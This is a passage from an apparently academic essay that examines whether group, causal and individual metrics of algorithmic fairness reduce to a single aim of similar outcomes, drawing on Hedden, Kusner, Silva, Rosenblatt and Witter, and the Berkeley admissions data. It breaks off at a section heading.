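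Kleinberg and colleagues make a version of this reply. They write that their three conditions seem to express "variants of the same general goal", namely that estimates should be equally effective whatever group a person belongs to. This gives some support to the idea that the group metrics are unified, but the goal isn't Poe and El Mestari's. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish their conditions from demographic parity, which they say is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment. Chouldechova leaves demographic parity out of her analysis because it is hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending. These researchers all accept unequal rates of favourable decisions, so equal rates can't have been their goal.

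Perhaps "outcomes" should include errors. Chouldechova gives a good reason to include them by working out what happens when a high-risk rating lengthens a defendant's sentence. Suppose it adds two years, and the false positive rates are 40% for one race and 20% for the other. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, members of the first race serve on average 0.4 years more. Unequal error rates thus produce unequal outcomes for people who behaved alike. But if the races' base rates differed, their overall average sentences would still differ after the error rates were equalized, and equalized odds permits this.

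Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose a broader principle: a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify inequality have different statistical prospects because of morally arbitrary traits. Someone who thinks that only repaying a loan justifies unequal treatment would arrive at equalized odds, and someone who thinks nothing justifies it would arrive at demographic parity. Predictive parity fits less easily, since the decision itself would have to count as the justifying feature. The principle unites several metrics by leaving open which features justify inequality, and the metrics' supporters disagree about that.

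In *Just Machines*, Castro in effect defends a rival thesis about the single conception of fairness that the metrics share. He argues that calibration, equal false positive rates and counterfactual fairness all track formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule, and that formal fairness is not enough. In one of his cases, officials offer free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men are more often violent, so the program wrongly flags more of them, but they can decline the offer and it is hard to see who has a complaint. In another case, officials deciding on bail equalize the false positive rates by holding women to a stricter standard than men. This satisfies the metric, but some women lose their freedom to make up for men's behaviour. Castro concludes that the metrics don't take into account whether a rule burdens people who are already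 worse off. Poe and El Mestari's thesis, on its strong reading, holds that the metrics express concern for those very people.

Kasy's *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) is even further from the strong reading. He argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision maker's interests, such as profit, and that under them bias is a departure from maximizing profit. Predictive parity is perhaps the clearest example, since a lender wants to know for its own reasons that a loan is equally safe in either group.

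Scholars have explained overlapping sets of metrics by a single aim, but they have named at least four such aims: similar outcomes, equally effective estimates, impartial rules and profit. The formulas fit all four to some degree, so there is reason to doubt that they alone can reveal the aim.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden argues that most of the group metrics are not requirements of fairness. He describes a prediction that is obviously fair and checks which metrics it violates.

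In his example, each person receives a random biased coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. A program uses each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads at the labelled rates, so ten of the 20 people in each room get heads.

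| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that prove right | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that prove wrong | 20% | 40% |

The program satisfies calibration but violates the other ten of Hedden's eleven criteria, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It ignores the rooms and uses the one feature that matters, and no other method would predict better. The program's rates differ between the rooms because room A contains clear cases and room B contains borderline ones. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, meaning not being unfair to people in virtue of their group, but he allows that violating them can be evidence of unfairness.

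Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the logic but deny that it applies to most machine learning. One can find a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release a defendant a thousand times, so it has to estimate his risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues think this matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. When a prediction overrides that claim, fairness may require something in return, such as an equal distribution of the harm from mistakes. A metric that is unnecessary for predictions about coins may therefore still be necessary for predictions about defendants.

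Hedden had partly anticipated this. He also imagines a case in which the people, not just their coins, are assigned to rooms at random, and a calibrated program predicts something like loan default from their ordinary features. The program can again violate the ten criteria without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. This version doesn't require data from one person only, so it seems to escape the objection. But nobody has suffered for belonging to room B, and one could hold that mistakes need equalizing only between groups with a history of disadvantage. Hedden concedes that his rooms are unlike races in this respect. Castro disputes even the exception for calibration. If the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, correcting a score for this makes it fairer but also miscalibrated against arrest records.

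The reasons each side gives matter more to the single-conception thesis than which side is right. Hedden considers a program that predicts heads for 60% of the people in one room and 50% in the other, and sees nothing unfair about it. His critics defend equal error rates because they share out the harm of mistakes. Neither side argues that groups should receive favourable decisions at similar rates.

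A supporter of similar outcomes could still accept Hedden's example, because it concerns predictions. Beigang (2022), in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, distinguishes predictions, which aim at accuracy, from decisions, which aim at allocating some good. One could agree that the predictions about the coins are fair and still want any prizes to go equally to both rooms. Hedden replies that attaching payoffs would not make his example unfair. But the distinction suggests that the thesis is most plausible for metrics that people apply to the allocation of goods rather than to the quality of forecasts.

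### Equal treatment

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis from June 2026, tries to separate equal outcomes from equal treatment. Under its definition, a model treats groups equally if its reasoning doesn't depend on group membership, either directly or through other features. A bank might mark members of group B down for their addresses and up for their years in the same job, so that the two effects cancel. Both groups then get loans equally often, but the bank still judges them differently.

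To detect this, the thesis proposes comparing explanations instead of decisions. Shapley values divide each prediction into contributions from each feature, for example −0.1 for the address and +0.1 for the job. An auditor trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from these contributions alone. If it predicts better than chance, the bank treats the groups differently.

Equal treatment in this sense is a group metric that implies demographic parity, but equal lending rates are not enough to satisfy it. The contributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant. If nothing about an applicant's group can be inferred from the contributions, nothing can be inferred from the prediction either, so the groups must have the same distribution of predictions. The perfect forecaster who lends to 60% of A and 30% of B would fail the test, since a high score makes membership of A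 more likely. Because the metric requires similar outcomes despite its name, it does not refute the middle reading, and it helps Poe and El Mestari's case.

### Whether similar outcomes always cost accuracy

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* claims that accurate outcomes and similar outcomes "will always be uncomplementary" unless the groups are already alike. Poe and El Mestari call this an existential threat to the field, because machine learning is then least useful where the need for fairness is supposedly greatest, and a simple quota could replace it.

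The remark about quotas is too strong. If the bank has to make 45 loans in each group and picks the borrowers at random, about half its 200 decisions will be right, compared with 85% if it can foresee repayment. A quota fixes how many people in each group get a loan, but the bank still needs a forecast to choose those likely to repay.

For the general claim, Poe and El Mestari cite a proof by Menon and Williamson that a model can maximize accuracy and fairness together only if the sensitive attribute and the outcome are perfectly independent. Menon and Williamson prove a more qualified result in the main text of their 2017 preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification*. They define a frontier F(τ), the extra error the best model makes when it must reach a fairness level of at least τ. The frontier never falls as τ rises, so demanding more fairness cannot improve performance. But the frontier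 stays at zero up to the level of fairness that the most accurate model reaches anyway. That level is high when the features are poor predictors of group membership, or when whatever predicts membership doesn't predict the outcome.

The perfect forecaster lends to B at half the rate it lends to A. If a regulator required a ratio of at least 0.5, the bank could comply without making any wrong decisions. The common 80% threshold would require at least 18 wrong decisions (60 loans in A and 48 in B), and full parity would require 30. There is a trade-off, as Poe and El Mestari say, but here it begins only when the required ratio rises above 0.5.

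Even full demographic parity sometimes requires no loss of accuracy. Suppose that 90% of one group and 70% of another would repay, and the bank knows only each applicant's group. The most accurate decision is to lend to everyone, so both groups get loans at the same rate even though their repayment rates differ. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) likewise finds that a fairness constraint can leave accuracy unchanged, depending on how the outcome and the sensitive attribute are related. Poe and El Mestari could answer that by accurate outcomes they mean outcomes that reproduce the population's real differences, but then the trade-off between accurate and similar outcomes would be true by definition.

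#### Biased records

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) raise two objections to the trade-off. One is that treating fairness and accuracy as quantities to optimize against each other is a choice, and that it assumes from the start that they conflict. Poe and El Mestari reply that how a problem is framed cannot create differences between groups. They are right on this point, since reframing the problem does not change the numbers 60 and 30.

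The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that researchers measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong. Cooper and Abrams give the example of American lenders who marked qualified black applicants as likely defaulters. Suppose the records count 70 people in B as defaulters, but ten of them would have repaid. A model that reproduces the records has a measured accuracy of 100%, but it is right about only 190 of the 200 applicants. A model that lends to all 40 good borrowers in B is right about everyone and narrows the gap in lending rates from 30 points to 20, even though its measured accuracy is only 95%.

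In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this idea by simulation. They added increasing amounts of bias to the labels or to the selection of cases, trained models on the biased data, and evaluated them on both biased and unbiased data. Their poster reports that fairness can often improve accuracy once one accounts for the bias. According to *How to be fair* (2024), the ordinary model tended to perform worse as label bias increased. But when selection was biased, all the fairness methods failed except a semi-supervised one, which also learns from cases without labels. A NeurIPS reviewer (2019) objected that all the data were synthetic and that the method assumes the unlabelled cases are fair.

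Poe and El Mestari accept that a fairness constraint can raise accuracy when the sample is unrepresentative, but they call this "happenstance". That seems wrong where the bias is systematic. If records consistently understate how many people in B repay, a push towards equal lending rates will tend to offset the error. They are right, however, that the benefit has a limit. In the example with ten mislabelled borrowers, the gap can shrink to 20 points without loss of accuracy, but closing the rest means making wrong decisions. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of a recorded difference is real, which depends on the population and so cannot be settled by a theorem.

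#### More information

Another proposal, which Poe and El Mestari attribute to Dutta and colleagues, is to collect more features about applicants. The rationale, as Cooper and Abrams explain it, is that the data may be less informative about disadvantaged groups, and that better data would make the model both fairer and more accurate. They worry that collecting more data means more surveillance of people whom the authorities already watch closely. Poe and El Mestari object that the proposal wrongly treats differences between groups as the result of inaccuracy.

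Suppose the bank with imperfect forecasts collects enough information to forecast perfectly. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 100%, and the 29-point gap between the groups' false positive rates disappears. The gap between their lending rates only falls from 32 points to 30. More information can remove the conflict between accuracy and equalized odds, but here it barely brings the bank closer to demographic parity.

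The perfect forecaster is thus a counterexample to the general claim if equal error rates count as group similarity. The groups differ by 30 points, yet the bank satisfies equalized odds and makes no mistakes. Poe and El Mestari could object that no real bank forecasts perfectly, and with imperfect forecasts, equalized odds usually does lower accuracy. If the imperfect bank could use only its own yes-or-no decisions, its best option would be to hold lotteries in B, refusing one in 12 of the people it had approved and approving a third of those it had refused. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, and accuracy would drop from 79% to 69%. But this loss comes from the bank's inability to predict better, and it disappears as the forecasts become perfect, while the loss from demographic parity remains.

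*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) shows that in many settings ordinary training produces calibration without any fairness constraint. It also proves that the closer a score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates equalized odds and demographic parity. This doesn't contradict the example of the perfect forecaster, because even the best possible score normally makes mistakes.

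### Which reading survives

Poe and El Mestari claim that the main group metrics all require "similar outcomes" and that similar outcomes reduce accuracy, but the two claims rely on different meanings of the phrase. If it covers equal error rates and equal repayment rates, it fits all the main group metrics, but similar outcomes do not always reduce accuracy. If it means equal rates of favourable decisions, the claim about accuracy is largely right when forecasts are good and records are trustworthy, but equalized odds and predictive parity do not require similar outcomes.

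The weak reading holds for the standard group metrics, because they compare a statistic across groups. The middle reading holds for demographic parity, disparate impact and, despite its name, equal treatment as the 2026 thesis measures it. The strong reading has the least support, and fits best where people use the one-sided disparate impact test on behalf of a disadvantaged group.

Poe and El Mestari's evidence from the word "bias" doesn't extend the middle reading. Researchers may well call every departure from similarity between groups a bias, but a gap in error rates is also such a departure. A better test would be to ask supporters of equalized odds whether they want the bank that lends to 60% of A and 30% of B without mistakes to change anything.

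## Whether causal fairness reduces to demographic parity

Poe and El Mestari's only worked example of a causal metric compares the lending rate if everyone were in group A with the rate if everyone were in group B. If no factor influences both a person's group and the features the bank uses, these rates equal the recorded lending rates of A and B, so the metric agrees with demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness is a harder case for them because it compares each person with how that same person would have been in the other group.

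Kusner and colleagues called counterfactual fairness "a counterfactual analog of demographic parity" when they introduced it, and proved a lemma about when it leads to equal rates. The lemma covers predictors built from latent factors, such as thrift, that the causal model assumes have the same distribution in both groups. Such a predictor satisfies demographic parity if the bank can work out the latent factors exactly from each applicant's group and features, and if any recorded features the predictor also uses are independent of group once those factors are known.

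The toy model from the first section meets both conditions. Belonging to A adds 10 to a person's income, so the bank can recover the latent factor U by subtracting 10 from the income of each member of A. If it lends to people whose U is at least 30, it lends to the same share of each group, because U has the same distribution in both.

Parity can fail if the bank has to estimate the latent factor. Suppose half of each group is thrifty, and the bank can tell from its records exactly who is thrifty in A but has no information about thrift in B. The estimated chance of being thrifty is then 100% or 0% for each person in A and 50% for everyone in B. Both groups have the same average estimate, but a bank that requires at least 60% lends to half of A and nobody in B. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm outputs averaged estimates like these. Strictly speaking, the bank's rule isn't counterfactually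 fair here either, since a thrifty person from A would have got a lower estimate in B.

Parity can also fail because of recorded features. Changing a person's group would not change her age, so a bank that lends to everyone over 30 and no one else is counterfactually fair. If 80% of A and 40% of B are over 30, it lends to 80% of A and 40% of B. Kusner and colleagues' definition even permits features that cause the sensitive attribute, such as the race of an applicant's mother. They advise people who find this objectionable to treat such features as sensitive too.

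### The claim of equivalence

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, go much further than the lemma. They offer a theorem for each direction.

One theorem is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. Write Ŷ_A for the decision a person would get if her group were set to A, and Ŷ_B for the decision if it were set to B. The proof amounts to

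P(Ŷ_A = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ_B = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ_B = 1 | S = B).

The left-hand side is A's actual lending rate, and the right-hand side is B's. The first equality follows from counterfactual fairness, which implies that the same share of A's members would have got loans if they had all belonged to B. The second equality requires the members of A, once placed in B, to get loans at the same rate as the people already there. To ensure this, Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the latent factors are independent of the sensitive attribute. The second equality fails for the bank that lends by age, because the members of A would still be older than the members of B.

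Rosenblatt and Witter point out that the causal models they know of have no arrows into the sensitive attribute or the latent factors, which makes the two independent. They also defend this independence on moral grounds, arguing that latent factors represent what a person can control and that people's worthiness should not depend on their race. But the latent factors in one of Kusner and colleagues' examples include whether an employer is prejudiced, which no applicant controls. The moral argument is also not evidence that the sensitive attribute and the latent factors are in fact uncorrelated.

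The other theorem is that a "trivial" modification turns a predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter declare the predictor's output to be the latent factor u, and the new predictor returns u. Parity ensures that u is independent of group, as their assumption requires, and setting S to another value leaves u unchanged.

The bank from an earlier example, which lends to 40 people who would repay in A and 40 who would default in B, shows the problem with this. Its lending rates are equal, so Rosenblatt and Witter's construction applies, with u set to 1 for everyone who got a loan and 0 for everyone else. The bank now counts as counterfactually fair, although u only restates its decision. The bank refuses a woman in B who would repay. If she had been in A and would still have repaid, she would have had a two-in-three chance of a loan, assuming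 the bank picks at random among the 60 people there who would repay.

Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they start with a predictor and no causal model, and then build a causal model of their choice. They accept that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness if someone has already specified the causal model. But an applicant who asks how the bank would have treated her if she had belonged to the other group is asking about the actual causes of her income and credit record, so the bank can't choose whichever causal model suits it.

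### The law school experiment

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the two ideas on data. They used a survey of American law students that Kusner and colleagues had used before them, and predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex. Two of the methods came from Kusner and colleagues:

- Level 2 estimates a latent factor, the student's knowledge, from a causal model and predicts grades from that alone.
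- Level 3 predicts each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, and uses only the part this leaves unexplained.

Two simple methods aim directly at demographic parity. Rescaling shifts and stretches each group's predictions so that all groups have the same average and spread. Percentile matching gives a student at the 70th percentile of her group the prediction at the 70th percentile of the whole population. For comparison, Rosenblatt and Witter included a model that uses every feature and one that leaves out race and sex. They call the second model Level 1, but Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 uses only features that race and sex do not influence.

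Rosenblatt and Witter tested for parity with the Kruskal-Wallis H statistic. It ranks all the predictions and measures how far the average rank differs between groups, here the four combinations of race and sex. A large H with a small p-value is strong evidence of a difference.

| Method | H | p-value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 829 | 2.53 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |
| Race and sex left out | 221 | 9.81 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.933 |
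| Level 2 | 0.346 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | 69.3 | 5.97 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Rescaling | 0.165 | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Percentile matching | 0.035 | 0.998 | 0.921 |

The Level 2 result fits the theorem that counterfactual fairness leads to parity. The groups didn't differ significantly in the test, although a high p-value doesn't prove that there is no difference. Level 2 also had the largest error of the six methods, so a school that wanted only parity would do better with simple rescaling. Level 3 had a lower error (0.908) than either simple method, which contradicts Rosenblatt and Witter's conclusion that the simple methods beat all the existing ones on accuracy as well as on fairness and speed.

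Level 3 is supposed to be counterfactually fair, yet it fails parity. Rosenblatt and Witter trace this to its latent factors, which turned out to depend on race and sex. The unexplained part of the entrance exam score alone had an H of 84.6. Kusner and colleagues noted that parity is a testable consequence of causal models like this one, so the failure is evidence that the model is wrong for these data. Level 3's predictions may therefore not be counterfactually fair. Parity is useful here as a check on the causal model rather than as the goal.

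The predictions for individuals are harder to reconcile with the claim of equivalence. Rosenblatt and Witter picked 40 Black men at random and compared how each method ranked them. The two parity methods, by design, ranked them in the same order as the model with all features. Level 2 and Level 3 produced orders that differed greatly from that model's and from each other's. Rosenblatt and Witter were surprised that methods which are fair "under the same definitions" could disagree so much, and they proposed also requiring a fair method to preserve the order within each group. But a student ranked near the top by one method and near the bottom by another has good reason to doubt that the two methods apply the same standard to her.

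### A counterexample with equal rates

Ricardo Silva, who introduced counterfactual fairness with Kusner and two others, wrote a rebuttal, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He constructs a predictor that satisfies parity but not counterfactual fairness, in a setting where nothing confounds the effect of group membership.

He gives each person two scores, one she would have in group A and one she would have in group B. The bank sees only the score for her actual group. Both scores are normally distributed, and their correlation, ρ, measures how closely a person's standing in one group would match her standing in the other. Suppose both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ is 0.5. The bank lends to anyone whose observed score is at least 0.5.

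Demographic parity holds, because the scores in A and B follow the same distribution. The bank lends to about 31% of each group.

Now take a woman from B with a score of 1. She gets the loan. For people with her score, the score they would have had in A follows a normal distribution with mean

ρ × 1 = 0.5

and variance

1 − ρ² = 0.75.

The threshold equals this mean, so she would have had a 50% chance of a loan in A. Her chance in B is 100%, so the bank violates counterfactual fairness. If ρ had been 1, she would have scored 1 in either group, and the bank would have satisfied counterfactual fairness. If ρ had been 0, her score in A would have been independent of her actual score, and her chance of a loan there would have been the overall rate of 31%.

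If the groups differ in mean and variance, the bank can subtract each group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, much as the rescaling method does in the law school experiment. The lending rates are then equal, and the same problem arises.

No dataset is enough to estimate ρ, because a correlation can only be estimated from pairs, and nobody has both scores. The records from A and B show only how scores are distributed within each group. Even an experimenter who could assign people to groups at random would see one score per person. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three rungs of a ladder: what the data show, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened to a particular person. Demographic parity belongs on the lowest rung and counterfactual fairness on the highest. Silva argues that anyone who claims to reduce the highest rung to the lowest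 must be relying on a hidden causal assumption.

The toy model makes such an assumption, namely that everyone in B would have earned exactly 10 more in A. A bank that aims only for parity might subtract 10 from every income in A. Under this assumption, the subtraction recovers U, so the bank also achieves counterfactual fairness. If the gain were 10 on average but varied from person to person, the incomes recorded in each group could stay exactly the same, but the bank's rule would no longer be counterfactually fair.

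Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the special case where the predictor uses only latent factors, group membership is unconfounded, and every influence of group membership counts as unfair. He rejects this as a general rule because it fails for predictors that use features such as age and for path-specific fairness. On the converse claim, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, he thinks Rosenblatt and Witter mistook a mathematical construct for a real cause when they relabelled the prediction as a latent factor.

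He was less surprised than they were by the unstable rankings, because the methods use different information and the available features predict law school grades poorly. To show this, he applied percentile matching to the students' true grades and to predictions from the model with all features. The two rankings were only weakly related, although neither involved counterfactual fairness. This is a fair reply to the complaint about instability and casts doubt on the value of preserving the ranking from a weak predictor. It also confirms that satisfying parity does not determine how a method treats individuals.

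### One causal standard and three group metrics

Counterfactual fairness sometimes coincides with a group metric other than demographic parity. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in three cases that the matching metric depends on how the data became biased.

In the first, the recorded outcome is wrong. Suppose race affects whether the police detect and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only features that race does not affect. These features have the same distribution across races, so counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity.

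Who is left out of the data may instead depend on both outcome and group, which Anthis and Veitch call selection on the label. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in each group would repay. A bank has records on everyone except 25 people in B who would repay but went to a rival. The bank judges people by thrift, which doesn't depend on group, and in each group it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Among the people on record, it lends to 50 of 100 in A (50%) and 30 of 75 in B (40%). This violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds.

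In the remaining case, selection on predictors, people are missing from the file because of their features and their group. Suppose half of each group is thrifty, 80% of thrifty people repay, and 20% of the others do. The file lacks 25 of the 50 thrifty people in B but includes everyone else. A bank that lends only to thrifty people, and to all of them on file, lends to 50% of the people on file from A and 33% of those from B, and 80% of its borrowers in each group repay. Calibration holds here, but demographic parity and equalized odds fail.

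Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding each kind of bias to a census dataset with an invented sensitive attribute. They trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each version and measured how far it was from satisfying each group metric. Values near zero mean that the metric holds.

| Group metric | With measurement error | With selection on the label | With selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
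| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

The results match the prediction, though Anthis and Veitch built the data to fit their assumptions. They also found that a counterfactually fair predictor can be more accurate than an ordinary one on unbiased data. With measurement error, the fair predictor was 77.0% accurate on the biased data and the ordinary one 82.8%, but on unbiased data the fair predictor was 82.0% accurate and the ordinary one 80.3%.

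Counterfactual fairness turns into equalized odds when good borrowers are missing from the dataset, which suggests that it is not just another method of reaching demographic parity. The causal test is the same for every applicant, but the resulting group rates depend on the data.

The matches hold in both directions only under strong assumptions. Group membership must carry no information about the true outcome through the features it affects. This rules out many real cases, such as when belonging to B lowers people's income and lower income makes them default. Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which means that no causal influences cancel out exactly. Silva's predictor achieves parity through such a cancellation, so it doesn't contradict their results.

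Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption for a natural process but a doubtful one for a model that someone has adjusted to be fair. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, point out that violations of it arise naturally when people design predictors. For example, a bank that subtracts 10 from every income in A deliberately makes two influences cancel. Anthis and Veitch suggest using group-fairness tools to achieve counterfactual fairness, but those tools may create the cancellations that their theorem excludes.

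### When only a lottery is fair

In Silva's example, many lending rules satisfy parity, including every rule that applies one threshold to both groups, but very few satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows how restrictive counterfactual fairness can be.

Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine a college that knows only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects scores through educational opportunities, but not by the same amount for everyone. Their conference slides give the example of three majority applicants who all scored 95 and would have scored 80, 85 and 90 had they belonged to the minority. Counterfactual fairness requires the chance of admission for applicants who scored 95 to equal their average chance at the scores they would have had.

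Suppose majority applicants who scored 95 have the best chance of admission, and could have had any score if they had been in the minority. Their chance must equal an average of minority applicants' chances at all those scores. No minority applicant has a better chance than they do, so the average can be this high only if every minority applicant has the same chance as they do. Every other majority applicant's chance must also equal an average of minority applicants' chances, so it is the same too. The college therefore has to admit everyone with equal probability, whatever their score. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age, but still not by test score.

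The result does not hold if race changes everyone's score by the same amount, because the college can then use two thresholds that differ by that amount, just as the bank in the toy model can subtract 10. With a correlation of 0.5, as in Silva's example, a bank that knew only scores and groups would have to hold a lottery. Kusner and colleagues avoid the lottery by treating an estimated latent factor as if they had measured it. Nilforoshan and colleagues instead judge a rule by what the college can observe.

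A lottery satisfies demographic parity, so this is another case where the causal standard leads to equal rates. But a lottery is an odd way to pursue equal rates alone, because a school could also achieve them by admitting the best-scoring applicants from each group and get far more graduates.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also examine causal metrics that resemble the group metrics more closely. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires the college to admit the same share of each race among the applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not graduate. It compares groups, as ordinary equalized odds does, and differs mainly in using the outcome that would follow admission. Poe and El Mestari's description of causal fairness as a change of technique is accurate for metrics like this, though the rates being compared are still not overall admission rates.

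Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, among whom one race had fewer educational opportunities. For every causal definition they tried, some other policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more people from the disadvantaged race. They prove that this happens for almost every possible population under mild conditions, though their result for counterfactual predictive parity covers only some common cases. This counts against the strong reading of the single-conception thesis, because a researcher who wanted to benefit an underprivileged group would have little reason to choose a constraint that can reduce the number of places that group receives.

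Silva replies that nobody should expect counterfactual fairness to solve such problems alone. He sees it as a filter that determines which information a prediction may use. A college can then make further decisions, such as setting a minimum intake from a disadvantaged background. He thus treats each group's share of places as separate from counterfactual fairness.

### Influences that people accept

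Under path-specific fairness, some causal influences of the sensitive attribute are acceptable and others are not, so group rates can differ even if the auditor knows the whole causal model and there is no confounding.

Kilbertus and colleagues express the idea with *resolving variables*. A variable is resolving if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some causal path runs from the sensitive attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

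Whether causal fairness reduces to demographic parity depends largely on which variables count as resolving. If none do, the sensitive attribute must not influence the decision at all, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe the result as a causal analogue of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, they get a causal analogue of equalized odds. The bank that predicts repayment perfectly and lends to 60% of A and 30% of B meets this second criterion, since group affects its decisions only through repayment.

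They also describe a more permissive approach, which accepts every influence except those that pass through a *proxy*, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. A bank's overall pattern of decisions must stay the same whatever names its applicants are given. Its lending rates could still differ widely between groups for other reasons. In both approaches, someone has to decide which variables to label. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which summarises the 2017 paper, calls such decisions "deliberate judgment calls about the fairness of causal influences".

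#### The Berkeley admissions

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. This gap violates demographic parity. Yet when the statistician Peter Bickel and two co-authors looked at each department separately, they found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

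Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex. Of 100 men, 80 apply to the easier department, and of 100 women, only 20 do. The university then admits 52 men and 28 women, although neither department treats the sexes differently.

If department choice is a resolving variable, such a gap is acceptable. Kusner and colleagues take this view in an appendix, arguing that applicants choose their department freely. Under their original definition, which counts every influence of sex as unfair, the same admissions would be unfair. Bhadane and colleagues prove that this definition implies demographic parity in their models of the Berkeley case. Two causal metrics thus classify the same admissions in opposite ways, and the difference between them is a moral judgment about department choice. Someone who thinks social pressure steers women away from certain departments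 could reject that judgment and object to the gap.

Bhadane and colleagues also question whether the data show that the departments didn't discriminate. Bickel's comparison is reliable only if nothing unrecorded influences both where people apply and whether they get in. An applicant's technical skill or home state could influence both. Equal admission rates within a department could then hide discrimination. For example, if the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a fair department would admit them at a higher rate.

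Bhadane and colleagues therefore use a test that allows for hidden causes. For each department, the test adds two shares: the share of all applicants of one sex who applied there and got in, and the share of all applicants of the other sex who applied there and got rejected. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the sum cannot exceed 100%. The six largest departments pass easily. But passing shows only that some model without discrimination fits the data, and models with discrimination may fit too, so Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these records. The test is also weak when applicants are spread across many departments. If no department attracts more than half of either sex, the sum stays within 100% even for a department that rejects every woman.

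Kilbertus and colleagues prove a related limit. They construct two causal models that generate identical data, including the predictions. In one, the sensitive attribute affects the prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other it also has an influence that nobody has accepted. Any metric computed from the data alone, such as demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration, must give the same result for both models, but supporters of causal fairness want to judge them differently.

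### How far technique explains the difference

Poe and El Mestari's claim that causal metrics differ from group metrics only in technique fits their own example and, more loosely, the causal versions of equalized odds. It also fits counterfactual fairness when a predictor uses only latent factors, nothing confounds group membership, and people regard every influence of the group as unfair. Many introductory examples are of this kind, which may be why causal and group metrics look so similar.

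Even in these cases, equal rates need not be the goal. Kusner and colleagues reject the metric that Poe and El Mestari use as an example, because it limits only the average effect of group membership. The bank in Silva's example lends to equal shares of both groups and still fails the causal standard. Kusner and colleagues would accept a gap of almost ten points in Berkeley's admission rates if the applicants' choices explain it. Someone who wanted similar outcomes for both groups would accept the metric and the bank's lending but object to the Berkeley gap.

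Poe and El Mestari could answer that the list of acceptable influences comes from outside the metric, as the distance d does in individual fairness. They would be right, and Kilbertus and colleagues say the same. But without that list, a causal metric does not settle which outcomes are fair. By Poe and El Mestari's own standard, it would then be empty, like individual fairness, and could not be a technique for making group outcomes similar. Once someone supplies the list, the metric may require equal lending rates, equal error rates or neither, depending on which influences that person accepts.

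## Whether individual fairness has content of its own

Poe and El Mestari don't count individual fairness as a conception of fairness because they think the similarity metric, and with it the standard of fairness, has to come from outside it. Philosophers have defended this point in detail, and it is largely right. But it doesn't follow that the standard is similarity between groups.

### What the rule leaves open

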